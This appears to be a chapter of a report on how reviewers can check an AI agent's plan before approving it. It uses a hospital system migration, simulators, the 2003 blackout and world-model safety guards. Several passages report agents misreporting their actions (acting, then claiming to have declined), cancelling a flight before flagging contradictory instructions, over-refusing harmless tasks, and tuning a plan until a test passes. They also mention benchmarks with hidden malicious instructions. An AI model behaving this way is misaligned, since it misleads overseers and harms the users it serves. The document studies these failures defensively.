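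Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers removed so many of the descriptions that POLAR refused almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method, presumably because the right outcome in some tasks was to change nothing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any benefit beyond cautious refusal, and that reward does not measure prevented harm. POLAR also never tests the sequence it finds. If the person describing a tool includes a way to undo it but forgets an irreversible effect, POLAR can approve an action that can't be fully undone.

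### Reversibility learned from experience

Older research tried to avoid handwritten descriptions. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots both to do a task and to return to their starting position, and interrupted the task when a return looked unlikely. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to judge which of two observations usually comes first. If an intact vase nearly always comes before a broken one, the break is probably hard to undo.

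Other researchers changed the agent's goal. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. These experiments used simulated environments, where an agent can break a vase thousands of times while it learns, whereas the hospital has only one old database.

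### Which steps decide whether a task fails

A reviewer with little time should start with the steps that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model with a successful run of the same customer-service task. Each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% in retail tasks and by 87% to 96% in airline tasks. A 96% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to about 14%. An extra or missing lookup cut the odds by at most 19%. The benchmark may exaggerate this difference, because an extra lookup leaves no change that could be wrong.

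State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so asking the user to confirm each one would interrupt roughly one turn in six. All six of the hospital's steps are on the reviewer's list anyway, but each will involve many lookups that the reviewer can skip.

The agent may not stop by itself when something is wrong. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 263 pairs of tasks and tested 17 models available by May 2026. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a flaw, such as contradictory instructions, that should make the agent decline or ask a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

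In 115 of the runs with a flawed task (2.6%), the agent acted and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. With a written plan, a reviewer can see that the cancellation comes before the check for a new seat and swap the two steps.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of delaying an irreversible decision, such as whether to develop a natural area. If a loss would be permanent and better information is coming, comparing average outcomes without accounting for that information makes acting now look too attractive. The value of being able to use the information later is called the quasi-option value.

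In the hospital example, using invented figures, deleting the database now saves £10,000 in storage and security costs. There is a 5% chance that the hospital later needs the database, in which case it loses £100,000. Deleting now is therefore worth £10,000 − 0.05 × £100,000 = £5,000 on average.

Now suppose the hospital waits until it knows whether it needs the database. Deleting it then saves only 9, and the hospital deletes the database only if it doesn't need it, which happens 95% of the time. In the other 5%, it keeps the database and saves nothing. The expected saving from waiting is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

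Waiting helps only if the hospital learns something in the meantime. If it waited and then deleted the database without checking, the value would be 9 − 5 = 4, which is worse than deleting it at once. The quasi-option value is therefore 8.55 − 4 = 4.55. An imperfect check still helps: if it misses one in five of the cases where the hospital needs the database, waiting is worth 7.64. Adding "wait three months" before the deletion doesn't improve a plan unless the plan also names someone to compare the records during those months.

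### Scoring and reordering the hospital's steps

The agent could draft the scores itself. *Task-State Governance* describes a screen that shows, before a rollback, which steps the software would restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically. A reviewer needs the same information before the plan starts. Suppose the hospital runs both booking systems on its own servers, keeps backups for 30 days, and can withdraw a licence cancellation within 30 days if the supplier agrees.

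| Step | Class | Way back | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export the records | R1 | Delete the copy | Someone outside sees it |
| 2. Import them | R1 | Empty the new system | Staff or patients start using it |
| 3. Switch the website | R2 | Switch back and re-enter new bookings in the old system | The old licence ends |
| 4. Text every patient | R4 | None, though a second text can correct the first | Never available |
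| 5. Cancel the licence | R3 | Ask the supplier to reinstate it | 30 days after cancellation |
| 6. Delete the old database | R4 | Restore a backup, if staff can still open it | 30 days after deletion |

The reviewer can ask what the hospital will know by the time it reaches each irreversible step. The plan as a whole is irreversible if it is judged by its least reversible step, but refusing it for that reason would mean the hospital could never replace its booking system, because it has to tell patients at some point and can't undo that.

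If the agent finished all six steps in a week, the text message would reach 400,000 people when the new system was a few days old. If the hospital then had to switch back, all of them would have a link to the wrong system, so sending the text makes the website switch harder to undo. Cancelling the licence makes it harder still, and may also leave staff with backups that no program can open.

The reviewer could send back a different order:

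1. In week 1, export and import the records, then compare them with the originals.
2. In week 2, move one clinic to the new system and text only its 1,000 patients. The website still sends everyone else to the old system.
3. In week 6, switch the website.
4. In week 8, text the remaining patients.
5. In week 20, save the old records in a format that staff can read without the old software, test that copy, and cancel the licence.
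6. After a year, delete the old database.

The hospital now texts some patients before it switches the website, and texts most of them later than the agent planned. If it finds a fault in the import in week 3, it has to ring 1,000 patients. Under the agent's plan, it would have to contact 400,000 and try to restore a database it had already deleted. The new order costs 20 weeks of licence fees, and the hospital has to protect a second set of patient records for a year.

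The year comes from the deadlines in the table. An undo is only useful if it is still available when the fault appears. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database, so they have to notice a bad change within a week. The hospital's 30 days would be enough for an error that stops patients from booking. But if the import has lost the record of a patient who comes in once a year, the hospital may not find out until the next appointment is due.

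## Running the plan in a simulator or a copy of the system

The reordered hospital plan starts by importing the records and comparing them with the originals. Staff could try both steps on a copy of the two booking systems before anyone approves the plan. A trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to list, because the software produces them. How much it reveals depends on its fidelity, or how closely it resembles the real system. A tool's preview mode has low fidelity and costs little. Staging copies, simulators and digital twins usually reproduce more of the real system and cost more, roughly in that order. But a copy of the booking software is more faithful to that software than any simulator would be.

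### Previews and dry runs

Terraform is a program that sets up servers and networks from a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform's preview reads the current state of the servers, compares it with the description and lists the changes that would make the two match. The preview usually takes minutes at most and could show a reviewer that a supposed update would delete a database and create an empty one.

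The preview does not show how the changed system will behave, and it can't include every detail of the changes. A sample preview from HashiCorp lists a new server's identifier as "known after apply" because it doesn't exist yet. Someone may also change the system between the preview and the real run. Terraform can save the previewed plan in a file and carry it out later, so the reviewer should approve that file and run a fresh preview if much time has passed.

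A dry run goes through more of the real process. In a dry run on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the server fills in missing settings, checks the request as usual and returns the result without storing it (Kubernetes, 2019). According to the Knative project, which makes an add-on for Kubernetes, no program starts during a dry run and outside systems receive no requests, so a program that crashes as soon as it starts could pass.

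A dry run can itself have side effects. For example, one of the checks in Kubernetes deducts each request from a quota. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, explains that developers have to modify such checks to recognise a dry run.

A database transaction offers something similar. It groups changes that the database either keeps or cancels together, so staff could import the records, count the errors and then cancel everything. But in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, cancelling a transaction does not return the numbers it took from a counter, according to the manual. If the new system takes patient numbers from such a counter, each rehearsal would use up 400,000 of them, and six-digit numbers would run out during the third. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a copy of part of the same manual, adds that if someone resets the counter during a transaction,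 everyone else sees the new value at once and cancelling doesn't restore the old one. Rehearsing on a separate database is safer.

### Staging copies

A staging copy is a separate installation of the same software, with copied data, for trying out changes. Because it runs the real import program, it can expose faults that a preview misses. For example, the new system might read "29" in a date of birth as 2029 instead of 1929.

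A staging copy leaves out the people and outside systems that the real system works with, such as the receptionists, the patients and the laboratory's computers. A rehearsal could text 400,000 real patients if staff leave the copy connected to other systems, but if they disconnect it, they can't test whether those connections work. Some suppliers provide test versions of their systems for the copy to connect to instead.

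The hospital would have to pay for servers and several days of staff time, and protect another set of patient records. It could replace the patients' names with invented ones, but that might remove the hyphens, accents and duplicates that cause import errors.

### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator can compute effects that a copy of the software can't show. A traffic simulator, for instance, moves imaginary cars through a road network using rules about speed, braking and lane changes. Researchers also train models to predict what software will do next, but those models learn from records of past behaviour instead of following explicit rules.

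The hospital could simulate its telephone desk on the day it texts its patients. If 20 receptionists each work eight hours and a call takes four minutes, they can answer 2,400 calls a day. If 2% of 400,000 patients call on the day they get the text, most of those 8,000 callers won't get through. Sending 100,000 texts a day for four days would reduce the number to 2,000 calls a day. A simulator would include what this arithmetic omits, such as callers who all ring in the first hour, or who give up and try again.

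The simulator can't estimate what share of patients will ring, so the hospital has to get the 2% figure from past messages, a small trial or, as some researchers propose, language models that answer surveys in place of patients. If 5% ring instead, the four-day schedule produces 5,000 calls a day and fails too.

A telephone queue is easy to simulate, but *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accurate model of a factory, hospital or city district can take a lot of specialist work to build and is expensive to update.

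A digital twin is a simulator of one particular system that receives data from that system as it changes. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), part of a report by the US National Academies, also requires the twin's predictions to inform decisions about the real system. A twin of the telephone desk would receive the length of the queue every few minutes and might recommend holding back the next batch of texts. The twin would still leave out anything its sensors don't measure, such as patients who never try to ring. The hospital would have to pay for the data connections and continual checks as well as the original simulator.

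### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The National Academies' report separates three checks on a simulator:

- Verification asks whether the program correctly solves the equations of its model. If one receptionist gets a four-minute call exactly every five minutes, there should be no queue. If the telephone simulator shows one, the program has a bug.
- Validation asks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. The hospital could simulate the day it sent last autumn's flu vaccination texts and compare the result with the queue it recorded.
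- Uncertainty quantification asks how far the answer could be off, and why. Running the simulator with between 1% and 5% of patients ringing would show that the four-day schedule has enough capacity only below 2.4%.

Validation applies to a particular use, so a simulator that predicts the queue well on ordinary Mondays may be wrong about a day with 100,000 texts. For digital twins, the National Academies recommend revisiting these checks as the real system, its data and the model change, and warn that a major change may mean rebuilding much of the twin. The hospital's plan is such a change. A twin that takes its appointment data from the old booking system would stop receiving that data when the hospital switched systems, which is when staff would most want its predictions.

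The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) still listed checking a twin continually, and under conditions outside its data, as research needs. Trained simulators can also produce output that looks flawless but is wrong. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging these simulators for safety-critical uses.

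### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator shows and what happens in the real system. Robotics researchers can measure it directly by running the same controller, a trained program that chooses a robot's movements, in a simulator and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates.

Suppose controllers A, B and C succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and in 50%, 30% and 20% of simulated ones. The average gap is large, at 30 percentage points. But the simulator ranks the controllers correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of rates, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, is 1.

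If C succeeds in 40% of simulated attempts instead of 20%, the average gap shrinks to 23 points, but the correlation falls to 0.65 and the simulator wrongly ranks C above B. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how much such mistakes matter. For each controller, it takes the largest real difference from any controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences. Here they are 0, 10 and 10 points, which average 6.7.

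Recent simulators often rank robot controllers correctly but misestimate their success rates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two controllers for each of three tasks in three settings, with 20 real and 80 simulated attempts per controller in each setting. In eight of the nine comparisons, the same controller did better in simulation and on the real robot. Random guessing would do at least that well only about once in 50 tries, although the nine comparisons aren't fully independent because they involve just three pairs of controllers. Nishizawa and colleagues don't claim that the simulated success rates match the real ones.

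*DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates on two tasks. The simulator ranked the three controllers correctly on both tasks, though a random guess at the order would be right one time in six. Most of its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which used soft objects, the lowest correlation was 0.897. Simulated scores can also be too high. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a trained simulator gave scores slightly above the real ones.

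The order isn't always right either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five controllers and nine tasks. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects the robot handled. The table gives the rank correlation for each kind of change. A correlation of 1 means the order in the simulator matches the order in reality, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

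| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the controllers in exactly the right order when the wording changed. When the appearance changed, it ranked the controller that did best in real tests fourth and the worst one second. A reviewer who had checked this simulator only on wording would have trusted it far too much. Training the controllers briefly on REALM data raised REALM's average to 0.875. With only five real attempts for each combination of controller, task and change, some of the real rankings may also be wrong.

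In *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulation predicted how often robots would complete household tasks, but not how often they would break separate safety rules, such as not knocking things over. This is the most worrying result for a review of side effects. The study compared three controllers across 12 matched combinations of controller, task and conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts at each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task, but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule. The simulator did reproduce some of the unsafe behaviour. For example, one controller knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and in reality.

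Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since a program judged the simulated attempts and a person judged the real ones. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. But a simulator's good record at predicting whether plans reach their goals is no evidence that it can predict their side effects.

A simulator may also exclude a failure by design. In the simulator used by Nishizawa and colleagues, an object attaches to the robot's gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. This prevents the unrealistic slow slipping that the physics software would otherwise produce, but the simulated robot then almost never drops anything because of a weak grip.

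Checking a simulator against reality requires the same real trials the simulator was meant to replace. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) presents a large simulated benchmark but compares its ranking with real robots on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two controllers succeeded both in simulation and on real robots, and one failed in both. As the paper explains, recreating the other scenes accurately would be very difficult, so the rest of the ranking remains unchecked.

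### Simulating failures on an electricity grid

Electricity grid operators have used simulation to review plans for decades. They follow a rule that the grid must stay reliable even if it loses any one important part, such as a generator or a power line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* calls this rule the "N-1 criterion."

Suppose an engineer wants to switch off a line for maintenance. A reviewer can check the plan as follows:

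1. Collect measurements from the grid, including which switches are open and how much power flows through each line.
2. Run a state estimator, a program that combines these measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltages and flows everywhere, including places without sensors.
3. Switch off the line in the model and recalculate the flows.
4. Remove one other part from the model, recalculate, and look for overloaded lines or unsafe voltages. Put that part back and repeat for the next one. This is called contingency analysis.
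5. If any of these failures would cause a problem, change the plan, for example by starting another generator first or waiting for a day with less demand.

A city might get 900 megawatts through three identical lines, each carrying 300 with a limit of 500. If a plan takes one line off for maintenance, the other two carry 450 each, so the plan looks safe after step 3. Step 4 shows that if one of those two then failed, the last line would have to carry all 900. The reviewer should refuse the plan until the city needs less than 500 megawatts or has another source of power.

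The method doesn't require anyone to predict why a line might fail. Its main limit is the number of combinations. A grid with 3,000 parts needs 3,000 calculations to cover all single failures, but about 4.5 million to cover all pairs of failures.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power in parts of the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) reports that the area had an estimated 50 million people and that the tools for simulating failures were out of action for most of that afternoon.

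MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 the estimates stopped matching the measurements because one line was out of service and the model still showed it as working. An analyst turned off the automatic runs while he corrected this. He had good results by 13:07 but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before he went to lunch.

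At 13:31 a large generator near Cleveland, Eastlake 5, shut down. MISO noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator wasn't running automatically. By then another line had touched a tree and failed. The model also showed that line as working, so the estimator still couldn't produce a valid result. An operator wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service, and MISO didn't check with the neighbouring grid coordinator until about 15:29. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41. Full automatic operation resumed at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to spread rapidly.

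The second line had no significant effect on power flow around Cleveland. It mattered only because the mistake about its status stopped MISO from simulating anything else.

FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland area, didn't simulate further failures after losing Eastlake 5, and it didn't routinely run such simulations after a loss of that kind. Its alarm software also stopped working shortly after 14:14. No alarm had been set up to warn of such a failure, and for more than an hour the control room staff didn't realise it had happened and assumed that their system was in a satisfactory state.

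Investigators later ran the missing simulations. They found that after a major line failed at 15:05, the loss of certain other parts would have overloaded lines beyond their emergency limits. When they put Eastlake 5 back into the model, those overloads disappeared. The first major FirstEnergy lines to fail that afternoon had touched overgrown trees while loaded below their normal limits. A simulator that disconnects lines only when they are overloaded would have missed these failures, but the N-1 check would still have covered the loss of each line.

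A reviewer who sees no warnings should ask when the simulation last ran successfully and whether its model of the system was accurate at the time.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a plan goes through 300 simulated runs without a failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the expression equal to 5%:

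(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a plan runs 300 times without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, 300 runs without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. For other large numbers of runs without a failure, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

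The limit may be too high for the hospital. If staff compare 300 randomly chosen records after the import and find no errors, nearly 4,000 of the 400,000 patients could still have a damaged record. Finding no errors in a sample of 3,000 would lower that number to about 400. Since a program can compare all the records in a few hours, sampling is useful only for checks that need a person, such as whether a doctor's note still makes sense.

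The runs also have to be independent. Importing the same copy 300 times with the same program would normally give the same result each time, so it counts as one run. The limit applies only to conditions that the simulator includes. If a simulated robot can't lose its grip, 300 runs without a failure can't be used to estimate how often a real one will drop a cup.

### When to distrust the hospital's rehearsal

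Suppose staff import all 400,000 records into a staging copy and the import program reports no errors. The reviewer should look for the following signs before relying on that result.

| Warning sign | How it might appear at the hospital | What the reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is out of date | Staff made it six weeks ago, and the supplier has since updated the new system | A fresh copy, with its date and software versions on record |
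| The data are too tidy | The invented names have no accents, hyphens or duplicates | One rehearsal with real records on a protected server |
| Nothing else is happening | Nobody books or cancels an appointment during the import | Two receptionists who make and cancel bookings while it runs |
| The check may be unable to fail | The program counts an appointment as copied even if its date is blank | Twenty deliberately damaged records, to see whether the check finds them all |
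| The test misses known faults | The pharmacy's last import lost some allergy notes, but the same test on those records finds nothing | A better test, which must find the old fault first |
| The agent has adjusted the plan to fit the test | It changed the import program 40 times until this copy gave no errors | A final run on records that the agent has never worked with |

Adding the damaged records is probably the best use of an hour. It would reveal a check that has silently stopped working, as FirstEnergy's alarms had, and staff can do it without understanding how the import program works.

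The reordered plan also lets the hospital measure its own sim-to-real gap. In the second week, one clinic with 1,000 patients moves to the new system. Before that, staff should write down what the rehearsal predicts, such as all 1,000 finding the right appointment. If 15 of them then ring to say theirs is missing, the rehearsal left something out, and the hospital should find out what before it moves the other 399,000.

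## Predicting the effects of actions with learned models

The hospital can rehearse its import on a copy, but it may have no way to rehearse cancelling the licence. Suppose the supplier's website has no practice mode, so a click on "Cancel" is final. For an action like this, a reviewer can try a world model, which has learned from records of past actions what usually follows them. The check works as follows:

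1. Record the present state, for example as a screenshot or the text of the page.
2. Add a candidate action, such as clicking "Cancel licence".
3. Have the world model predict the next state. It might predict a page that confirms the cancellation and no longer has a button for downloading data.
4. Have a judge, often a second language model, score the prediction against the goal and a set of safety rules.
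5. If the score is too low, try a different action or ask a person.

To look further ahead, the reviewer feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, which produces a rollout. Most existing systems check one action at a time while an agent is working, so each check starts from a real screen. When a reviewer checks a whole plan before approval, only the first prediction starts from a real state.

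ToolEmu, an early system built by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate software tools and another model to check the resulting runs for harm. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures it found would also be failures with real tools. In 2024, Yu Gu and colleagues applied a similar idea to websites with WebDreamer. A language model described in words what each possible click would lead to and scored the descriptions, and the agent took the click with the highest score. Both systems relied on what general-purpose models had already learned about software. Later systems add training on recorded actions, explicit safety rules, or both.

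### Predicting the next screen in office software

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a world model that predicts how the screen in Word, Excel or PowerPoint will change after an action. A model that reads both images and text first describes the change, based on the screenshot and the action. An image editor then redraws the screenshot to match the description. Most of the screen stays the same after a click, so the description focuses the system on the small part that matters, such as a dialog box opening.

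The training data were 2,876 steps from agents' successful runs, and GPT-5 described what changed after each step. Guan and colleagues removed steps that left the screen looking the same. This made the data cleaner, but the model saw no actions without a visible effect and few that went badly wrong. Reviewers want to know about those actions, and a model trained this way may well predict success by default.

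Guan and colleagues tested the world model with four agents, each of which proposed several actions, looked at the predicted screens and chose one action. The agents' task scores rose by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 45.6% to 47.2%. When the agents saw the written description as well as the picture, two of the four did worse than with no world model. The researchers suggest that the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other, or that the errors in both added up.

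They also had agents choose their next action from the predicted description alone. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action as it did from the real screenshot in 56% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 47%.

### Predicting risk on a phone

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict the next screen and judge safety for agents that operate phones. The model first checks the user's request and refuses anything openly malicious. Then, before each tap, it takes the screenshot and the proposed action, describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the task stops.

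Examples of dangerous phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues assembled 148,000 training items from several sources:

- 59,000 general safety examples in text, such as requests for help with violence
- 33,000 phone screens with an action, its effect and a safety label
- 8,000 invented descriptions of safe and unsafe actions in popular apps
- 48,000 yes/no questions about what the next screen will contain

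They tested the guard on 150 risky and 100 harmless phone tasks. They report weighted scores, which imply roughly these completion rates:

| Agent | Risky tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |

The guard prevented most of the risky completions, but it also refused 17% to 26% of the harmless tasks. That refusal rate may be acceptable if a false approval is a hundred times as bad as a false rejection, as in the hospital example, but on an ordinary phone people would probably turn the guard off.

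The predictions were only moderately accurate. The model answered 76.2% of yes/no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people and 50% for guessing. On recorded runs, it caught 81 of 102 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 41 of 102 safe ones. The main comparison doesn't include a guard with the same safety training but no prediction, so it's hard to tell how much the predicted screen contributed.

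### Predicting delayed harm

Some actions do no harm until much later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to make one project run. The project works, but other programs that needed the old version break, and fixing them may mean reinstalling the system.

A rollout might reach the point where those programs break, but Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable because the screen can change, or an attacker can add something to it, at any stage. SafePred instead asks a language model to predict, from the current state, both the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action is irreversible or will block later steps. The model then lists any safety rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation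 and revises both the action and its plan.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from WASP, which contain hidden malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard, evaluates only the current state and action.

| Guard | OS-Harm: kept to the rules | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: kept to the rules | WASP: task completed |
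|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Task completion and safety both improved, probably because the explanations also helped the agent return to its task. Tasks took about three times as long as they did without a guard.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved it, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of those with no guard. SafePred raised this to 44, and removing the long-term prediction brought it back to 41, so the whole effect is three tasks. A general safety prompt also raised it to 44, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper reports that SafePred's completion rate on these tasks was 35%. This is probably a copying error, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35% and the figure matches SafePred's overall rate.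 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks represent delayed harm poorly.

They also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 answers that larger models gave on OS-Harm. With it, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks. Because the training data came from the same benchmark, this score may overstate how well the model would do on new tasks.

### How errors build up over a rollout

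If a world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all of the first *n* steps correctly with probability 0.98ⁿ. For 30 steps, the probability is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, so almost half of 30-step rollouts contain an error. To get 95% of them entirely right, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate at each step.

Errors are rarely independent, so the share of correct rollouts could be anywhere from 40%, if no two errors fell in the same plan, to 98%, if they all fell in the same few plans. Accuracy figures also usually come from tests that start from a real state, whereas a rollout continues from the model's own predictions. If the model misses that the hospital's import gives patients new numbers, every later prediction about the laboratory starts from the wrong numbers, and the judge does not detect the error.

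A result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage such errors can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in a 2002 paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one simple form, a plan has *H* steps and each resulting state has a cost between 0 and 1. Let *V* be the expected total cost in the real system and *V̂* the expected total cost in the model. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most *δ*. Then:

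|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *δ* × *H*(*H* + 1) / 2

After one step, the real and predicted probabilities can differ by up to *δ*, after two steps by up to 2*δ*, and so on. Adding *δ* + 2*δ* + … + *Hδ* gives the formula. For a 30-step plan with *δ* = 0.001, the predicted total cost is within 0.47 of the true one, out of a possible 30. With *δ* = 0.02, the limit on the error is 9.3. Doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples the limit.

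The lemma depends on assumptions that a reviewer can rarely check:

- The model and the real system start in the same state and follow the same plan.
- The state contains everything that affects what happens next.
- The cost of each state is known and bounded.
- The limit *δ* holds in every state the plan can reach.

The last assumption rules out using a simple accuracy score. Software often responds in one definite way, so a model that is right in 98% of states may be completely wrong in the other 2%. In those states *δ* is 1, and the formula gives an error limit of 465 for a total that can't exceed 30. Other versions of the lemma average the error over the states the plan visits, but the reviewer would then need to know the model's accuracy on this particular plan.

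### True predictions that hardly helped

A review can fail because the prediction is wrong or because the judge draws the wrong conclusion from a correct prediction. One way to separate these causes is to give the judge the actual outcome instead of the prediction. If the decisions barely improve, a better world model would not have helped much.

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents on 360 everyday desktop tasks and 169 tasks in scientific software. At each step, an agent proposed three actions, and a judge based on the same model picked one. To show the judge what would actually happen after each action, the researchers saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out the action, took a screenshot and then restored the saved state. They looked one, two or three steps ahead.

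In some runs, the agent and the judge also had a tutorial for the task. People found 110 of the desktop tutorials and checked them by following the steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote all the others after searching the web, and nobody checked those. The table gives the share of desktop tasks that Qwen3-VL-32B completed within 50 steps. The predicted descriptions come from R-WoM, a text-based world model that Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison.

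| What the judge saw | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predicted description, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Predicted description, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| True screenshot, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| True screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

With a tutorial, seeing the true future added almost nothing to the score, and looking three steps ahead raised it only to 58.0%. The two other models in the study gave similar results. In scientific software, Qwen3-VL-32B completed 40.2% of tasks without looking ahead and 42.4% with three true future screenshots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tutorials made a large difference there, since the same agent and judge completed only 18.3% of tasks without them.

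Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted 2,116 failed runs, in which the judge was given true screenshots, by cause of failure. The most common cause was that the agent and judge misjudged whether the task was finished, so the judge might stop too early. The next most common cause was not recognising progress, and the judge often repeated an action that had already failed. People didn't check these labels, so the exact order may be unreliable.

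Looking two steps ahead with true screenshots did help when there was no tutorial, adding 3.2 points within 50 steps and 4.2 points within 15. True screenshots also helped in some cases where a tutorial left out steps. Kai Mei and colleagues, who created R-WoM, had reported gains from its predictions, and Nguyen and colleagues found gains of 0.4 to 2.0 points without a tutorial. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the original R-WoM tests never included a judge with a tutorial and no predictions, so the tutorial may account for much of the reported benefit. Nguyen's team also rebuilt WebDreamer's predictions, which changed the score by between −3.7 and +0.1 points.

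All three models came from the Qwen family, and none of the judges had been trained to use predictions. Stronger or specially trained judges may do better.

The study also measured only whether agents completed their tasks, which is one of several questions the reviewer has. A tutorial for the hospital's new booking system would explain how to switch the website over, but not that the hospital's transport service reads the old database. Looking ahead could be more useful for finding side effects on systems like the transport service, but these experiments didn't test that.

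### An exact copy that agents misused

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to look ahead. Nine models played two puzzle games, navigated simulated rooms and controlled a robot arm. At each turn, an agent could act in the environment or try the action in an exact copy of it. The copy made no prediction errors, so any harm from using it had to come from how the agent used it.

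Agents varied widely in how often they consulted the copy. Five of the nine models used it at least once in 7% to 27% of tasks, including GPT-5 at 21%, and the other four did so in 53% to nearly 100%. In the same study, some models answering questions about pictures used their tool less than 1% of the time, but that tool was a video generator rather than an exact copy.

Access to the copy lowered average success for six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick consulted the copy in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Access helped in some cases, such as a game about crossing a frozen lake, where GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell in all four kinds of task.

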